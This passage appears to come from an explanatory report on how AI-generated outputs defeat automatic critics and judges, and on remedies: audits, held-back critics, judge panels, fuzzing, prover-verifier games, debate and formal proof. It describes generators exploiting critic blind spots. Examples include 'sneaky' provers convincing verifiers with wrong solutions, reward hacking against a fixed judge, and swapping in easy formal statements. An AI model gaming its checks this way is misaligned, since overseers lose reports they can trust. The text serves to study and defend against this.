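We can't tell from the critic's own verdicts how far selection pressure has raised its miss rate, so restoring the value of a pass requires outside information. Some precautions take almost no effort, such as limiting the number of attempts and shrinking a winning score towards the average. Others take more work, from a few dozen expert readings to a complete formal proof.

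### Auditing the outputs that passed

The simplest remedy is to have experts check a random sample of passed outputs. If they check 60 and find 15 wrong, the precision of a pass is about 75%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 84%. The user doesn't need to know p, t, f or the number of attempts, because the sample reflects all the searching, revision and training behind these outputs. The experts would need to check about 290 outputs to narrow the interval to about 5 points either way.

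The result is an average and can hide large differences. Suppose 40 of the 60 outputs passed on the first attempt and 20 passed later, with 4 errors in the first group and 11 in the second. Early passes are then right 90% of the time and late ones 45%. The second figure comes from only 20 outputs, so its interval runs from 26% to 66%. A user who relies mostly on late passes should audit more of them.

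An audit's accuracy also depends on how many errors the experts miss. If they miss one wrong output in five, the sample probably contains about 19 errors rather than the 15 they found, and precision is closer to 69%. Training the generator can make experts miss more. Wen and colleagues found that people approved more of a generator's wrong answers after it was trained than before.

The figure goes out of date when the generator changes. It is also subject to the winner's curse. If a user audits ten equally good generators with 60 readings each and keeps the one with the best result, that result will be about 9 points too high on average.

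### A critic the generator has never met

A second critic can raise precision if the generator has never searched, revised or trained against it. Suppose precision after the first critic is 75%, and the second critic wrongly rejects 10% of the remaining correct outputs. Precision rises to 90% if the second critic passes 30% of the remaining errors, but only to 79% if it passes 70% of them.

Running the second critic on the 15 wrong outputs from the audit can show which case is closer. If it passes 5 of them, its miss rate on such errors is about 33%, with an interval from 15% to 58%. Precision after both checks would then be between 82% and 95%.

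Choosing a model from another company does not guarantee different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two responses was better and compared their answers with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Across all the frontier models tested, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same one.

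The errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small judges were right just 66% of the time, which cancels most of the benefit of the low correlation. At these rates, a second frontier judge would agree with 96% of a first one's right choices and 60% of its wrong ones, so agreement would multiply the odds that a choice is right by 1.6. A small judge would agree with 67% of the right choices and 45% of the wrong ones, for a factor of 1.5. The second critic needs to be accurate as well as different, which is why a human specialist is often worth the expense.

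It is safest to use the second critic once, at the end, and keep its comments private, so that the generator can't start revising against both critics.

### Asking more judges

Another common idea is to take a majority vote among several judge models. This would work very well if the judges made mistakes independently. Nine such judges that each miss 30% of errors would together miss only 10%, and if each passed 90% of correct outputs, the majority would pass nearly all of them.

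Real judges tend to miss the same errors, and then voting can lower precision. Let T and F be the shares of correct and wrong outputs that a single judge passes, and T_k and F_k the shares that a majority of k judges passes. Iyengar proves that the majority has lower precision than the single judge exactly when

F_k / F > T_k / T

Voting hurts when it increases wrong passes by a larger factor than correct ones.

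In Iyengar's example, 40% of outputs are correct, and every judge passes the same 90% of them. Of the wrong outputs, 60% are persuasive. Each judge has a 75% chance of passing a persuasive wrong output and a 5% chance of passing any other wrong output. A single judge therefore passes 47% of wrong outputs, and precision is 56%. A very large panel passes all the persuasive wrong outputs and none of the others, so F, the share of wrong outputs passed, rises to 60% and precision falls to 50%. If each judge instead had a 60% chance of passing any correct output, a large panel would pass all the correct outputs, and precision would rise from 46% with one judge to 53% with the panel.

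Iyengar tested the condition with eight judge models, comparing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls. On MATH-500, the competition problems used earlier, nine calls raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05. The share of correct answers that passed rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes mostly confirmed the mistake. Precision fell on 61% of the problems but was almost unchanged on average.

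On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut wrong passes by a quarter and raised correct ones by 7%. Precision rose on 86% of the questions, and with 64 candidates per question, the share answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points. A user can tell which case applies by running the judges on a small labelled sample.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel holds. Nine frontier models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 human annotators was the gold standard. If the average correlation between the judges' errors is r, the effective number of votes among k judges is

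k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0.391 between judges' errors, nine judges provide about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time.

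The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the loss from the correlation. Some of these items are ambiguous enough that people disagree about them, so the numbers may be different for proofs.

Hossain and colleagues point out that effective votes alone don't predict accuracy. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the combined panel was right 91.5% of the time, while the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 93.3% of the time with 1.4 effective votes. Voting, like repeated readings by one judge, helps mainly against random misses, but revision and training push outputs towards errors the judges share.

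### Probing the critic for faults

Some faults are easy to find before any generator exploits them. Security engineers use fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd or malformed inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied it to automatic checkers for arithmetic answers, requests to software tools and short programs. Each checker had a version with realistic bugs and a stricter version. Ray used rules to generate wrong outputs, such as text with the right number early on and a different one at the end, and recorded which passed.

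The buggy versions passed 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool requests and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict versions passed none. Adding the missing checks one at a time showed which ones mattered. For arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut wrong passes from 100 of 120 to 28. A check for contradictory answers then made no difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining 28.

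Ray planted these bugs deliberately, so the rates are weak evidence about checkers in general use. But an existing open-source checker, math-verify, also passed 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer, and some users would accept such answers. A stricter checker rejected all ten without rejecting any correct answers, though it could read fewer formats.

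Finding such faults takes very little search, and a generator in training makes thousands of tries. When Ray drew outputs from a fixed pool, two tries were enough to fool the buggy arithmetic checker in 94 of 100 trials, and four were enough in all 100.

Judge models need testing too. Gupta and Joshi report that some approve an answer consisting of a single colon. In one study they cite, Llama-3-70B passed meaningless symbols and stock opening phrases 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. These models are older, but repeating the test on a new one takes minutes.

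A clean result is easy to misread. One tool in Ray's tests accepted none of 80 bad requests, but only because it could not parse any of them. The test cases also aren't a random sample of a generator's mistakes, so passing none of 300 shows only that those particular faults are absent, not that f is below 1%.

### Retraining the critic

When a generator learns a critic's blind spots, the user can train the critic on errors the critic missed. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in repeated rounds, using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A language model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing a smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. At the start of each round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on solutions from the original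 prover and all earlier rounds.

The verifier became harder to fool, so the sneaky prover needed more training in each round to find convincing errors. The verifier also got better at picking a correct solution from a large set. Verifiers about a hundredth the size of the prover withstood every attack after the first round, for as long as the attacks lasted. The method failed with far smaller verifiers. It also failed with verifiers as large as the prover, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

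The errors that still got through became subtler. People with 45 seconds per solution caught fewer of them in later rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study may have been flawed. People got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but that prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax".

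Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the loss by dividing the work between two models. One learned to solve problems, and the other learned to rewrite the solutions, without changing the answers, so that a small verifier could check them. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a single prover that did both jobs. The single prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its low score. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

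Both methods need known answers for training, so users can't apply either one directly to open problems or philosophical arguments. They would have to train the critic on solved problems and hope that the improvement carries over.

Retraining can also damage a good critic. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) considers outputs that must meet two conditions, such as the right format and the right answer, with a separate checker for each. Suppose the user tests the format checker by measuring how often it scores a fully successful output above a failed one. Perfect ranking would give 100%, and random scoring would give 50%.

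A perfect format checker can't distinguish successes from failures that have the right format, so it ranks those pairs at chance. If a share q of failures has the right format, the checker ranks 1 − q/2 of all success-failure pairs correctly. In one experiment, training raised q from 16% to 96%, and the checker's measured score fell from 92% to 51%. The score fell because the generator had almost stopped making format errors; the checker still ranked successes above badly formatted outputs more than 99% of the time.

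Retraining the checker on new outputs can make it worse. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with programs that process heart recordings on a small device, where one checker predicted whether a program would fit the device's memory and speed limits. The original checker ranked programs almost perfectly. After retraining on recent outputs, labelled by overall success, its score fell to about 90% with one type of model and to between 52% and 57% with another. When the retrained checker helped choose programs, more of them broke the limits.

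Even correct labels for memory and speed did not always help, because few recent programs broke those limits. Adding an equal number of older outputs, with their errors, kept the score at 100%. Kirchner and colleagues' training mixture similarly keeps old errors. These checkers were small classifiers, and nobody has run the same test on a large judge model.

The user should therefore test each checker on the errors it is meant to catch. If those make up only 5% of current failures, finding 100 of them means labelling about 2,000 failures, which is much more work than keeping old failures on file.

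### Giving the critic an opponent

A critic may also do better if a second model argues against the generator. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two models a long story and a question with two possible answers. Each model argued for a different answer, using quotations that a program checked against the text. The judge could not see the story. In the comparison condition, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

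| What the judge saw | Model judges right | Human judges right |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing | 54% | 78% |
| Two models debating | 76% | 88% |

Since the two answers were equally likely to be right before the debate, a model judge's verdict multiplies the odds that the chosen answer is right by about 3, and a human judge's verdict multiplies them by about 7.

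The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive, partly by sampling several and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. More persuasive arguments made the judge less accurate when a single model argued, as Goodhart's law would suggest, but more accurate when two models debated, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than it helped the other side. This also held for judge models that had not helped choose the arguments. The main comparison kept the best of 16 arguments, which is mild optimization pressure of about 1.8 nats. The verified quotations also gave honest debaters an advantage they would lack in most philosophical disputes.

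Later studies, in which the judge could see everything the debaters could, had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairs of models on code and logic problems, and debate beat a single advocate in three. Debate helped when the opposing model was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked that model's objections instead of just summarizing them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

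*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate under the strongest pressure, with a generator training against a fixed judge. The generator was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Flash Lite. Without an opponent, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy on mathematics problems fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Adding an opponent that criticized each solution kept the verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy with the opponent was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for training on the true answers.

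Training with an opponent used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the generator to write solutions. Slower training may explain part of the delay, though not the higher peak. In early runs without a word limit, the opponent wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favored long texts. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a detailed objection. Without such limits, the opponent can lower t by getting correct solutions rejected.

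People may gain more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, arranging for about half to start with a false belief. Reading a debate raised the share who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single advocate did not help. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain the drop.

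The verdict of a judge who chooses correctly between two statements 57.6% of the time is still weak evidence, multiplying the odds by only about 1.4. Weighted voting among several people did better, at 65.3%. Neither voting nor discussion significantly improved the accuracy of model judges.

### Replacing judgment with formal proof

The most demanding remedy is to require a proof that a computer can check. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues explain its advantage over testing programs in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*. A program with a bug that affects one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. A formal proof covers every input, so apart from faults in the proof checker, f is zero for the property that the formal statement describes, and more attempts, revision or training cannot raise it.

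The difficulty now is that t can be low, because many correct programs never get a proof. On Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 142 programs that passed the tests. Given up to 50 attempts per program, it proved 29 of them correct. For the other 113, it proved neither that the program was correct nor that it was wrong. If nearly all 142 are correct, t is about 0.2, and failing to find a proof lowers the odds that a program is correct by only a fifth. Newer models would probably prove more.

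A valid proof can also answer the wrong question, as most of Aletheia's technically correct proofs did. Even published formal statements have faults. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five collections of formal problems, though it confirmed only 398 of these by machine. Some statements were so weak that proving them would establish nothing, and others could not be proved.

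Search can exploit these faults if the generator writes the statement as well as the proof. Suppose the real theorem is too hard for it, but one translation in 20 is accidentally easy to prove. A generator that tries ten independent translations then has a 40% chance of producing a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The person who posed the problem should therefore approve the formal statement before the search begins, and the generator should not be able to change it. Reading one statement closely usually takes far less time than checking a long proof.

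### Matching the remedy to the pressure

| Remedy | More attempts | Choice by score | Revision | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of passed outputs | Yes, with late passes counted separately | Yes, if experts read the winners | Yes, on final versions | Yes, if repeated as the generator changes |
| Held-back critic | Yes, if it misses different errors | Yes, if it misses different errors | Yes, if its comments stay private | Yes, if it supplies no rewards |
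| More judges | Against random misses | Against random scoring errors | Little help with shared blind spots | Little help with shared blind spots |
| Fuzzing | For the faults it finds | For the faults it finds | For the faults it finds | For the faults it finds, before training |
| Retrained critic | Yes, if f falls | Yes, in tests on school mathematics | Not tested | Yes, if old failures stay in the data |
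| Opponent | Not tested | Yes, under mild pressure | Not tested | Yes, with limits on the opponent |
| Formal proof | Yes, for a fixed statement | Yes, for a fixed statement | Yes, for a fixed statement | Yes, for a fixed statement |
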